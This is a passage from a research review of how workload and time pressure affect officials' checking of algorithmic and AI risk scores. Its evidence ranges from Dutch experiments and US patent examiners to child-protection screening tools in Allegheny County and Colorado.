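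The civil servants had a particular reason to be wary, because they answered the survey in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and officials had wrongly accused many families, often of foreign descent, of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the difference between the two sources was small enough to be due to chance (6.9% against 8.8%).

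These results are often read as reassuring about overreliance, and they partly are, because most participants clearly did not just follow the score. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc were testing whether people follow advice more when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a human, so someone who deferred blindly to both would not count as biased. The task also has no right answer. If the score really was 95% accurate, some of the people who overrode it may have relied on it too little.

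### When the advice fits what people already think

The second study also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The researchers gave the low-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or one common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6% the teacher with the Dutch name.

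The evidence for this is borderline. The difference is statistically significant on the one-sided test that the researchers had planned (p = 0.04) but not on a two-sided one (p = 0.08). Most of it came from participants who thought that human experts had produced the score (12.9% versus 6.2%), rather than those who thought an algorithm had (11.6% versus 10.6%). The study was too small to show whether the supposed source of the score really affects the difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc do cite similar results from Green and Chen (2019), whose participants followed a criminal risk score more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

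Civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher when the teacher had a Moroccan name (5.0%) than when the name was Dutch (8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, at least for a while. They acknowledge that some civil servants may have given the answer they thought proper, because the invitation came from a panel with links to the government.

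Police officers also trusted advice more when it matched what they already thought. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch officers up to three short crime scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing). A fictional AI predicted the suspects' escape route and recommended one of two places for the officer to go. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place they would expect to be right. For instance, cash machine robbers usually leave by the highway in a fast car, so officers would expect the place near the highway to be right.

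Officers rated their trust in unexplained advice at an average of 5.3 on a seven-point scale when it matched their expectations and 4.7 when it did not. Adding an explanation made no significant difference. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) also found that explanations had little effect in a predictive policing experiment with retired officers and lay people. A mixture of text and visuals raised the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions.

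When a wrong recommendation matches an official's own wrong hunch, the official has no reason to check it. A heavy workload may make this problem worse, because officials with time for only a few checks will tend to spend them on recommendations that look surprising and miss errors that confirm a prejudice or a habit. This is conjecture, however, because nobody in the Dutch experiments was short of time.

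### What is missing for officials

Neither Alon-Barkat and Busuioc nor Selten and colleagues varied how busy the officials were. Selten and colleagues mention pressure to decide quickly as one reason officers might behave differently in the field, and they call for field experiments.

An experiment by König and Weissmueller (2025), *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate Empathic Engagement with Clients to Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, is somewhat closer to the question. They asked 300 German civil servants about delegating to AI some client interactions that usually call for empathy, and varied how much efficiency the AI would bring. Efficiency had some effect on the civil servants' willingness to delegate, but whether the AI would serve clients well mattered most. This is mildly reassuring about their motives, though one would expect officials to put clients first when answering a questionnaire.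 The experiment also does not show how they would treat the AI's output when clients are waiting.

Research on officials is still addressing questions other than workload and time pressure. *Value alignment in the public sector* (2026), an online experiment registered in June 2026, tests how a fictional office's management style and the way it presents AI affect frontline officials' decisions. Researchers could use a similar design to study workload by telling half of the officials that 30 more files are waiting, though this would be a weak substitute for a real backlog.

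### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether the experimenters created pressure with a countdown or a queue, which give people different reasons to stop checking. The pathologists had ten seconds for each image and couldn't save unused seconds for the next one, so they had little reason to accept the AI's estimate early. In the joke experiment, every second spent on one customer made the others wait. In the cost-benefit rule for checking, a queue raises λ, the value of a minute of other work, while a countdown only limits t, the length of the check.

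Staff cuts create pressure mostly through a queue of waiting cases, not a time limit on each case. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, an earlier paper on the pathology experiment, that pathologists' deadlines also come from the volume of specimens. On this point the joke experiment is the better guide to public agencies, despite its subject. But its queue disappeared every five minutes, when a new round began, while an official's backlog carries over from week to week. The experiment cannot show how months of backlog would affect the official's patience with checking.

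The experiments also differ in how much work a check involves. Members of the imaginary school board had the score and the written evaluation side by side in one table and could see in seconds that they conflicted. Even a very busy official would probably notice that. The low rates of deference in the Dutch studies therefore show what people do once they have noticed a conflict, but they are much weaker evidence of what a screener would do if finding the conflict meant phoning a school.

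Feedback and repetition can also increase deference. People in the joke experiment could make well over a hundred decisions, saw the result of each one and deferred more as time went on, whereas the school board made a single decision with an algorithm it had not used before. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that deference could become more common as officials get used to software that performs well, as happened in aviation. But in an experiment they cite by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), people predicting whether defendants would reoffend hardly changed their decisions in response to an algorithm, even after feedback that it was very accurate. People may be less willing to give up their own opinion about crime than about jokes.

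The effect of stakes is harder to guess. A participant who recommends the wrong joke loses a few cents, while an official who closes the wrong report may leave a child in danger, so officials are probably more willing to spend time on a check. The pathologists were unpaid volunteers who had no clinical background on the images, and according to the earlier paper, they may have been less diligent than at work. But officials make similar decisions all day for years, mostly without incident, and those decisions probably don't all feel momentous.

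Researchers also differed in whose answers they kept. In their first two studies, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc excluded anyone who failed an attention check or finished the survey in under three minutes. This is normal practice in online research, where a very fast answer usually means that the person isn't reading. But officials who are too rushed to read are the ones whose behaviour is most uncertain. Selten and colleagues kept inattentive police officers in their sample, reasoning that officers will not always be concentrating when they use such a system at work.

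## What heavier workloads do to official decisions made without AI

No experiment has yet given officials a real backlog, but staffing rules and outside events have created backlogs many times, mostly in offices without AI. Records from those offices can show how pressure changes people's decisions. Comparing busy offices with quiet ones can mislead, because busy offices may have different cases. For example, if an appeals court gets busier because more people file hopeless appeals, its judges will reject a larger share even if they read each one as carefully as before. The better studies therefore look for changes in workload that are unrelated to the merits of the cases.

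### Half the time for each patent

The clearest evidence comes from the US Patent Office, where examiners spend an average of 19 hours deciding whether an invention deserves a patent. The Office allots more time for complex fields and less for examiners at higher pay grades, with each promotion cutting the allotment by 10% to 15%. For an application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14.

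Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million decisions between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions across grades, so lasting differences between strict and lenient examiners cannot explain the results. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a small group of examiners, so a promotion should not bring easier applications. To test this, the researchers checked two things examiners cannot influence, the applicant's size and whether the applicant had already filed in Europe or Japan, and found that neither changed much with promotion.

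The table shows how examiners' decisions changed between grade 7 and grade 14, after allowing for their years of experience.

| | Average across all grades | Change by grade 14, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | +10.3 |
| Rejections based on obviousness, as a share of all rejections | 45% | −4.6 |
| Earlier work cited in the patent that the examiner found, not the applicant | 55% | −2.0 |
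| US patents that Europe and Japan both allowed too | 44% | −7.0 |

Without adjusting for experience, the rise in grants is 18.6 points. The second and third rows come closest to measuring checking. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner has to find several earlier patents or publications and explain how a skilled person would have combined them, which takes longer than other kinds of rejection. The examiner's share of citations is a cruder measure of searching, and it fell only slightly.

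Promotions tighten examiners' schedules, but they also raise pay, and the last two let examiners sign off on more of their work without review. But examiners also get pay rises within a grade, with no change in their hours, and their grant rates did not keep climbing with their pay. Grant rates also rose at the early promotions, which do not change the formal rules on review. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may informally relax their review at every promotion. However, the grant rate jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted down again, so supervisors would have had to relax their review and then gradually tighten it, which seems unlikely.

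By their ninth year at grade 14, examiners' grant rate was more than five percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. This decline suggests that they slowly learn to prepare a rejection in less time. Officials may adapt to a staff cut in the same way, but it could take years.

Patent examiners who are short of time are more likely to grant an application because the law presumes that it deserves a patent. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a good reason to refuse must grant the patent, and a grant needs almost no written justification. A junior examiner quoted in a 2010 consultants' report described the job as "essentially fighting for my life".

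Nobody can say exactly which of the extra patents were invalid. But the European and Japanese offices spend more on each application and apply similar standards, so their decisions are a rough guide to what an American examiner with more time would have done. Suppose, in line with the estimates in the table, that an examiner's grants rise from 60 to 70 per 100 applications, while the share that both foreign offices also allow falls from 50% to 43%. Both foreign offices then allow about 30 of the patents in either case, which means they would have accepted almost none of the ten extra patents.

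### Judges with too many cases

Appeals judges do something closer to checking a recommendation, since they start from another judge's decision and either affirm or reverse it. In 2002, the US Justice Department sped up its handling of some 56,000 deportation cases, and people who lost appealed in very large numbers. Caseloads rose by more than 40% in two of the regional federal appeals courts, the Second and Ninth Circuits, and far less elsewhere. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, studied these courts' unrelated civil cases, such as copyright and civil rights disputes. The immigration appeals had bypassed the district courts where the civil cases began, so they could not have affected the civil cases before those cases reached the appeals courts.

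The two courts that gained cases began to reverse district courts less often in the civil cases. Something similar had happened in the Second Circuit a few years earlier, when five of its 13 seats were vacant. That episode is closer to a staff cut, because the court lost judges instead of gaining cases.

One explanation is that reversing takes longer. Ruggero Aldisert, a federal appeals judge, warned in 1997 that some rulings would survive only because a reversal requires a carefully researched opinion. Officials face the same incentive when they must give written reasons for rejecting a software recommendation but not for accepting it. But Huang had data on whole courts, not individual judges, so the drop in reversals could also have come from overloaded courts holding fewer oral arguments or giving more work to staff. The lower reversal rate also doesn't prove that the courts made more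 mistakes. Appeals judges' advantage over trial judges comes partly from having more time to think, so it may be reasonable for them to defer more when they have less time.

Social Security judges, who hear appeals from people seeking disability benefits, also work under pressure to decide quickly. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2021 that since 2007 the Social Security Administration had expected each judge to issue 500 to 700 decisions and dismissals a year. The agency had not documented how it arrived at that range.

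Shumway and Wilson (2022), in *Workplace disruptions, judge caseloads, and judge decisions*, used retirements to study what happens when these judges get busier. After a colleague retired, the remaining judges issued 5% more decisions for six months, which is only 12 to 18 extra cases per judge at the expected pace. With the mix of cases held fixed, their share of favourable decisions fell by 1%. The change is small for any one judge, but Shumway and Wilson estimate that because of it, 16,600 claimants in their sample did not receive benefits they otherwise would have.

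The estimate does not show how many of those claimants were entitled to benefits. A retirement also takes an experienced colleague out of the office, so the extra cases may not account for the whole effect. It is also unclear why busier judges would refuse more people. A refusal leaves the agency's earlier decision in place, but it is not necessarily less work, because the claimant may appeal again and the judge has to write a decision that can withstand that appeal.

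The judges' response looks much smaller than the patent examiners', mainly because their workload changed much less. A judge who decides 5% more cases in the same hours has about 5% less time for each. If the effect on patent examiners is proportional to the cut in their time, a 5% cut would raise their grant rate by roughly one percentage point. For a judge who normally finds for 60% of claimants, a 1% fall in that rate is 0.6 of a percentage point. The jobs are very different, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it gives some idea of what a modest cut in time per case might do.

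### Who gets less attention

Overloaded officials may also rely more on stereotypes, which take less effort than learning about each person. *Reducing Minority Discrimination at the Front Line* (Andersen and Guul, 2019) reports four randomised experiments, including a field experiment that reduced teachers' workload. The results support the idea that officials discriminate partly to cope with heavy workloads.

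Denmark's unemployment offices provided a much larger test in 2020, when the pandemic raised unemployment by 20% and hit some offices harder than others. Kolstad (2023), in *Overburdened Bureaucrats*, examined records of officials' dealings with more than 380,000 unemployed people and found that those of non-Western descent did not receive fewer services as workloads rose. Kolstad suggests that the unusual circumstances of the pandemic, the way the offices are organised or the professional norms of their staff might explain this.

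The Danish result is good evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which any sudden overload makes officials discriminate more. The extra work may still have done harm, though. Kolstad tested for a difference between groups, and that difference could have stayed the same even if every client had received a shorter and less careful interview.

In Oklahoma, school counsellors' workloads fell instead of rising. State policy requires a counsellor for every 450 high school students, so a school whose enrolment passes a threshold should hire another one. *Does Reducing Street-Level Bureaucrats' Workload Enhance Equity in Program Access* (Bell and Meyer, 2023) used regression discontinuity to compare schools on either side of the threshold, with 4,155 yearly observations of 385 schools from 2005 to 2014. The outcome was the share of students who received two kinds of college aid for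 people on low incomes. These were the federal Pell Grant, which requires a notoriously difficult form, and Oklahoma's Promise, a state scholarship for which counsellors track students' progress and certify that they have met the conditions.

Many schools did not follow the rule closely. In the result tables of *Burden Reduction Strategies to Improve Equity in Program Access* (Bell, 2024), crossing the threshold added only 0.16 of a counsellor's post on average, though it cut the number of students per counsellor by about 81. The share of students with a Pell Grant averaged 27.2% in schools below the threshold and was 3.6 points higher above it. The share with the state scholarship averaged 12.7% below the threshold and was 1.7 points higher above it.

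Bell also estimates much larger effects, of 32 and 15 points, for hiring one full counsellor. These estimates are extrapolated from a difference of about a sixth of a post, and both narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance. When the researchers compared only schools within 225 students of the threshold, the estimates fell to 12.5 and 4.0 points, and neither was clearly different from zero. Estimates that also adjust for fixed differences between schools are larger, at 44 and 18 points for the same narrow group, but very imprecise. Schools above the threshold also had about 1.6 more teachers. The researchers adjusted for teacher numbers, but the extra teachers could still explain some of the difference.

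The benefit appeared only after 2007, when the state made its scholarship harder to get. In those years, crossing the threshold brought a school about 2.6 more Pell recipients among Native American students, 1.9 more among Black students and 0.5 more among Hispanic students. The estimate for White students was 0.9, higher than for Hispanic students but too uncertain to rule out chance. Bell and Meyer conclude that lighter workloads help disadvantaged minority students most, which is plausible because a counsellor with more time can help students who are stuck on the paperwork. But these estimates are better evidence that extra counselling time helped students than that it helped some groups more than others.

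### Comparing the responses

Only Frakes and Wasserman had any measure of how thoroughly officials looked into a case. Researchers in the other studies observed decisions or services and inferred the effect on officials' attention. So the direct evidence that busy officials search less comes from one agency, where examiners' own citations fell modestly and obviousness rejections fell somewhat more.

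More evidence supports the idea that pressure moves officials toward the easier outcome. This idea fits the findings on patent examiners and appeals courts, where one outcome plainly took less work, but it fits those on Social Security judges less well. The evidence on stereotyping is the most mixed, since Andersen and Guul's experiments support an effect of workload but Kolstad reported a null result. One possible reason is that officials in the Danish unemployment offices had less freedom than teachers to treat people differently, but neither study tests this.

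The pressure also lasted for different lengths of time. The Social Security judges were busier for six months, and the Danish offices faced a sudden shock in an emergency, when people may put up with long days because they expect them to end. Patent examiners lose hours permanently, so an agency that permanently cuts its staff is more like the Patent Office in this respect.

### When the easy answer comes from software

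The patent examiners had the same default for every application, whereas an AI recommendation gives staff a different default for each case. Hurried patent examiners grant too many patents, and a manager can see the grant rate rising. If hurried hotline screeners accepted every recommendation, they would make whatever mix of errors the software makes. The share of reports sent for investigation might hardly change, in which case a manager would see nothing wrong in the monthly totals.

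In the appeals courts, the default differed from case to case, but it was the ruling of a judge who had heard the evidence. The losing side had also hired a lawyer to point out the ruling's mistakes. If judges with that much help reversed fewer rulings when they were busy, an official who has to find the software's mistakes alone might be even more inclined to let them pass. But parties mostly appeal rulings they think are wrong, while most of a good tool's recommendations are right.

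Officials at the Danish unemployment offices and Oklahoma's schools had no recommended answer to rely on. Kolstad's null result is therefore weak evidence that workload won't make officials defer to software. Software could also improve hurried decisions, as it did for the pathologists working against a countdown.

None of these officials could respond to pressure by ignoring the default. An appeals judge has to rule on the decision under appeal, and a patent examiner who does nothing leaves the application pending. But a hotline screener can ignore a risk score and decide without it. Only records from offices with software that produces such scores can show whether busy officials ignore them more often than they defer to them.

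## Workload and the child abuse screening tool in Allegheny County

Allegheny County has records of this kind going back to August 2016, when its child abuse hotline began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. One group of researchers has compared staff decisions on busy and quiet days. Others have studied what staff did when the tool displayed wrong scores, how new and experienced staff used it, and what pressure staff felt to agree with it.

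### From the call to the decision

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the state defines it. Staff decide whether to investigate other reports, which mostly allege neglect, and they consider the score only in those decisions. A screener spends an average of 25 to 35 minutes taking a call, looking up the family and writing the report, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022).

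The screener then runs the tool, which estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from the home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. Scores run from 1 to 20, and each covers a twentieth of the children in the records used to build the tool. A report takes the score of its highest-scoring child, so high scores are common and the average is about 14. The screener recommends a decision, sometimes after a colleague has visited the family, and a supervisor makes the final one. The investigators who take over never see the score.

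At both ends of the scale, the software also proposes a decision. Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the rules in April 2024:

| Score | Children in the household | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol", without the number | Screen in |
| 1 to 12 | All aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", without the number | Screen out |
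| Any other combination | | The number | None |

Supervisors can override a default if they document their reasons, and the county says they regularly do. In the tool's early years, they overrode about a quarter of the screen-ins that the county then called mandatory. The share was 37% among the 1,494 mandatory screen-ins from December 2016 to July 2018 that Cheng and Chouldechova examined.

### Busy days and quiet days

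Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Load on Child Welfare Screening*, used 64,870 reports to see whether staff departed from the score more often when they were busy. They counted a departure when staff screened out a report with a high score or screened in one with a low score. Reports with moderate scores could go either way. The researchers had two measures of workload, the number of reports per screener that day and the number of cases the whole agency had open. For each, they estimated a curve:

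log-odds of a departure = a + b × load + c × load² + other factors

If b is negative and c is positive, the curve is U-shaped, and departures are rarest when the load equals −b/(2c). Tang and colleagues found a negative b and a positive c for both measures, and concluded that staff depart from the score more often when workload is low or high than when it is moderate. In their view, staff admit more low-risk reports when the agency has spare capacity and reject more high-risk ones when it is short of it, which compensates for the tool not accounting for workload. An earlier abstract of the same work, *Predictive Risk Models-Human Teaming and the Impacts of System Load* (2023), also reported the U-shape.

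Two of the five authors work for the county's Department of Human Services. They know the hotline well, but their employer has an interest in a finding that its staff and software complement each other.

A later, anonymised draft, *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload on the Screening*, makes the same claim based on 40,647 reports received between January 2017 and November 2022. The study does not seem to have appeared in a journal.

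In both drafts, staff screen in fewer reports when their workload is higher. In the 2024 draft, one more report per screener lowers the probability of an investigation by 2.7%, from 47.6% to about 46.3%. The agency's open cases seem to matter more. The later draft's estimate implies that 100 more open cases would reduce the share of reports screened in from 48% to about 41%. However, the number of open cases changes slowly, so this estimate could also reflect anything else that changed over the same months, such as the pandemic or the county's rules for the tool.

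### Where the curve turns

The evidence for the U-shape is weaker. In the 2024 draft, b is −0.165 and c is 0.035 for reports per screener, so departures from the score are rarest at 0.165/0.07, or about 2.4 reports each. The daily average was 2.85, which is past that low point. On a day with four reports each, the odds of a departure would be about 10% higher than at the low point. If the departure rate were 36% at the low point, it would be about 38% on the busier day.

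The later draft doesn't reproduce this result. It finds no relation between the number of reports that arrive in a day and departures from the score (coefficient 0.001, standard error 0.001). But it fits only a straight line, which can miss a U-shaped relation.

The remaining curve is for the agency's open cases, counted in tens. Its b is −0.128 and its c is 0.0003, so the turning point is at about 2,130 open cases. The highest number on any day in the data was 2,129. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that departures became rarer all the way up to the busiest day, and that the rising side of the U lies outside the data.

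But this calculation is sensitive to rounding. A coefficient printed as 0.0003 could be between 0.00025 and 0.00035, which puts the turning point between roughly 1,830 and 2,560 cases. The lower figure is below the average of 1,898 and would put many busy days on the rising side. The maximum of 2,129 is also a little doubtful, because the same table gives a median lower than the minimum. The researchers could settle the matter by publishing the unrounded coefficients and testing whether departures rise at the top of the range.

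Even a clear U-shaped relationship with the number of open cases would be weak evidence of how much time screeners have to check the tool's recommendations. Caseworkers elsewhere in the agency handle those cases, so a screener has the same amount of time for each call whether there are 1,700 open cases or 2,100. If screeners do respond to the number of open cases, they are probably trying to avoid adding to their colleagues' workload.

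The number of reports per screener is closer to what a staff cut would change, but 2.85 seems low for an overloaded office, since at half an hour each those reports take less than an hour and a half. Screeners also handle many calls that never become reports needing a decision. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) watched screeners take 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool. The number of reports may therefore be a poor measure of how busy a screener was.

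In a test resembling a staffing experiment, Tang and colleagues used the number of screeners scheduled for a shift to isolate changes in workload unrelated to the reports themselves. They say their main results stayed qualitatively the same, but they give no figures. They also planned to use unexpected absences, such as sudden illness, which would have been even better. The later draft mentions neither method and instead describes unfinished work on matching similar reports.

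The sample is also a problem because about 16% of the reports concern families already under investigation or receiving services. Cheng and Chouldechova left out families under active investigation because screeners have no discretion over them. The later draft adjusts for such families but keeps them in, so some of the outcomes it relates to workload may not have been up to the screeners.

### Departing from a score without checking it

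Screeners can depart from the tool's score without checking it, and can check it without departing from it. One screener might read the whole file, phone the child's school and conclude that a score of 19 is about right. Another might glance at the same score, remember that the investigators are overloaded and recommend closing the report. If a heavier workload makes departures more common, staff may be checking more, checking less, or applying a stricter standard for what deserves an investigation.

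The later draft counts a departure whenever staff screen out a report with a score of 15 or more, or screen in one with a lower score, and 36% of decisions meet this definition. The definition adds to the problem because the tool has no default for most scores in the middle of the range, so a screener who sends a report with a score of 14 for investigation has not rejected any recommendation. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that workers using a similar tool disregarded scores in the middle of the range, so many of these "departures" may come from people who did not consider the score.

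This measure can fit some decisions badly. Kawakami and colleagues saw a supervisor close a report with a score of 13, partly to avoid burdening the caseworkers. Tang and colleagues describe this response to workload, but the later draft's measure would count the decision as agreement with the tool because 13 is below 15.

Neither draft shows that departures on busy days led to better or worse decisions about children. The later draft gives overall error rates, including a false negative rate of 2.28%, which concerns cases where staff screened out a report and a child was removed from the home within 90 days. Comparing that rate on busy and quiet days would be an obvious next step.

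The argument that these departures help depends on evidence that investigations take longer when the agency has more of them open. In the 2024 draft, a 1% increase in open investigations was associated with investigations lasting 1.6% longer. In the later draft, the figure is below 0.2%, which makes the benefit of holding back reports look much smaller.

### When the tool showed the wrong scores

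A software fault provided a better test of whether screeners checked the tool's recommendations. From the tool's launch until February 2019, some database queries returned zeros instead of the real figures, so the tool often missed parts of a family's history. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could still see the correct records in the county's databases.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown for 10,946 reports received by the end of 2017. The displayed score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and exactly right in 22%, although most errors were small. The fault also affected the flags marking reports that staff were to screen in unless a supervisor approved closing them. Of the 2,849 reports that should have had a flag, 1,958 did not.

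Staff sent those 1,958 reports for investigation about as often as correctly flagged ones. More generally, the odds that staff would send a report for investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when the same true score was displayed correctly. Investigations of these families were more likely to end with the county offering services or reopening an old case, which suggests that staff were right to be concerned.

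Staff may have done worse when the tool wrongly recommended an investigation. They screened in reports with a mistaken flag more often than similar reports without one, and the resulting investigations less often led to services or a reopened case. This would fit automation bias, but only 41 reports had a mistaken flag, and the difference in screening was not significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.02).

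The fault affected some kinds of family more than others, which complicates the encouraging result for low scores. The families whose scores were too low may have been riskier in ways that were obvious from the call, in which case someone who ignored the score altogether would also seem to catch its errors. But staff as a whole were not ignoring the tool. After its launch, the share of reports screened in rose from 65% to 77% among those that qualified for a flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest.

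The researchers suggest that access to the original records and "the time to inspect them" may have helped staff avoid the errors. Many screeners had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. If having time made the difference, a staff cut could undo much of this success, but the researchers had no data on workload.

Researchers could now test directly whether workload lets more of the tool's errors become decisions, by checking whether staff closed more reports with mistakenly low scores on busy days. The workload records begin in January 2017 and the fault lasted until February 2019, so they overlap by about two years. The same fault complicates the existing workload study. When staff departed from the displayed score in those two years, that score was often wrong, and neither draft lists the fault among its controls.

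### New and experienced staff

Staff cuts and high turnover change both how many people answer the phones and who they are. Cheng and Chouldechova studied 28,736 reports handled by 76 screeners between December 2016 and December 2019. Eleven screeners had worked at the hotline before the county introduced the tool, 16 had joined afterwards, and 49 were temporary or occasional staff, whom the county brings in to help with the workload. The temporary staff handled a quarter of the reports.

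Newer permanent staff followed the score a little more closely than experienced staff. With a report's other recorded features held constant, each extra point on the score raised the chance of the report being screened in by 0.8 percentage points for experienced screeners and 1.1 for newer ones. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points for experienced screeners and 21 for newer ones. Temporary staff followed the score as closely as experienced staff did, so lack of practice with the decision can't be the whole explanation.

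Newer staff followed the score more closely, but they don't seem to have checked it less. When the software fault made the displayed score too low and the report had no flag, experienced, newer and temporary screeners were all about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to screen the report in than when the same displayed score was correct.

All three groups had more trouble with scores that were too high than with scores that were too low. Overall, staff screened in reports with inflated scores at a rate less than four percentage points below the rate for reports where the same displayed score was correct. Either inflated scores are harder to notice, or staff would rather investigate a family unnecessarily than miss a child in danger. Together with the mistaken flags, this suggests that Allegheny's screeners are most likely to miss errors that lead to unnecessary investigations.

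Cheng and Chouldechova stress that they studied patterns in decisions and could not tell whether closer agreement with the score was better or worse. Supervisors told them that experienced screeners sometimes get the more complex reports, which could explain some of the differences between the groups.

### Pressure to agree

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours at the hotline, watching and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. Staff were clearly checking the tool's scores, and they described two cases in which they overruled it. In one, the tool had given a high score after someone included a father's record, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In the other, the score was low, but the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting, and the tool could not account for the visit.

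The county told screening staff little about how the tool worked, to stop them from manipulating what they entered, so they had to work out what it could miss. They bet on what a score would be before running the tool, or ran it with and without a family member to see how the score changed. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 for no apparent reason. These experiments take time, and an overloaded office would probably give them up well before it stopped reading files.

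Some staff also said that they occasionally followed the tool against their own judgment. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the high-risk default, and several people thought there was an unspoken limit on overrides, though nobody knew what it was. This suspected limit resembles the limited supply of overrides in the model by Pokharel and colleagues, except that these staff had to guess its size.

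Overriding the high-risk default also required a written explanation, which the tool's designers wanted to make people stop and think. Staff found writing it tedious, and one supervisor who rarely heard back saw it as a waste of time that added to the workload. The replies that did come mostly explained why the score was right. Staff believed they disagreed with the tool less than before, partly because they had given up on improving it.

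The workload study found fewer investigations at busy times. If paperwork were the main influence, busy staff would override fewer high-risk defaults and send more of those families for investigation. Concern for the investigators may outweigh the effort of explaining an override in writing. One screener guessed that following the tool every time would require at least 50% more caseworkers, and caseworkers had complained to a supervisor about being sent to families who seemed to be in no danger. But the workload study does not separate reports with a default from the others, so busy staff could be accepting more high-risk defaults while closing more of the reports that have none.

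The thirteen people's accounts show that an override rate can fall because staff have become tired of arguing. The accounts cannot establish how often the events they describe happened, and the researchers did not compare busy days with quiet ones.

### Where the default made a difference

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, offer the most favourable evidence about the tool, which Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop. They studied reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, the county screened in reports about Black children 11 percentage points more often than reports about White children, and six points more often among reports with the same risk score, which staff could not yet see. The tool narrowed each gap by about three points. It also narrowed the gap in how often children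 were removed from their homes within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

Most of the change came from high-risk reports, where the software usually sets the decision to "screen in" unless a supervisor changes it. Decisions also varied less between workers. Judging by later removals, missed cases and unnecessary investigations became less common for both Black and White children. Following the tool more often therefore seems to have improved decisions on average.

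This comparison shows the effect of introducing the tool with the staff the county had at the time. Those staff overrode many of its defaults and caught many scores that were too low, so the results include any benefit from their checking. An office with too few staff to check the tool's output might benefit less from it.

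## Field trials of risk scores in busy child protection offices

Allegheny County gave its score to every screener at once, so researchers there have mostly compared decisions before and after the launch. In other child protection offices, researchers have compared decisions made with and without a score over the same period, or recorded staff as they used one. These methods make it easier to see whether a score replaces staff's own scrutiny or leaves them more time for it.

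Either could happen in an office with only minutes for each report. In Douglas County, Colorado, where Eiermann and colleagues timed team meetings, a report took 12.15 minutes on average. Teams spent about three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new allegation and just under three on their first discussion. If a score summarised the history so well that nobody had to read it, a team would save about three minutes, which it could spend on the allegation or on more reports.

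### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) describe a trial they ran in another large Colorado county for 17 months from November 2020. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the team could open a risk score from 1 to 20, much like Allegheny's, while for the rest the same screen showed no score. Households stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. The results cover 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports.

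A team member read the caller's account aloud before anyone opened the score, and the team then discussed the case until everyone agreed on a decision. Staff knew from their training that nearly all the information behind the score was in records they could look up themselves, and that none of it came from the new allegation. They did not have to use the score, but they recorded it in 73% of the cases where it was available and may have looked at it in others.

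Grimon and Mills then followed the children through hospital records from the whole state.

| Hospital visits per child after the report | Average without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.54 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Admissions with an injury | 0.17 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.14 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Visits related to substance exposure | 0.08 | −44% | 0.06 |

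None of these falls is statistically significant at the 5% level. An index that combines these kinds of visit with two rarer ones fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had not specified this index before the trial, but most other ways of combining the visits gave similar results. The share of children with the most extreme values of the index also fell, from about 1.5% to 0.6%. So there is reasonable evidence that the score reduced harm to children, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

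Teams achieved this without investigating more families, sending about 30% of children's cases for investigation with or without the score. Having the score did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often, but they seem to have made better choices among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. Children whose reports the team closed with the score also had somewhat fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards, although that difference is borderline.

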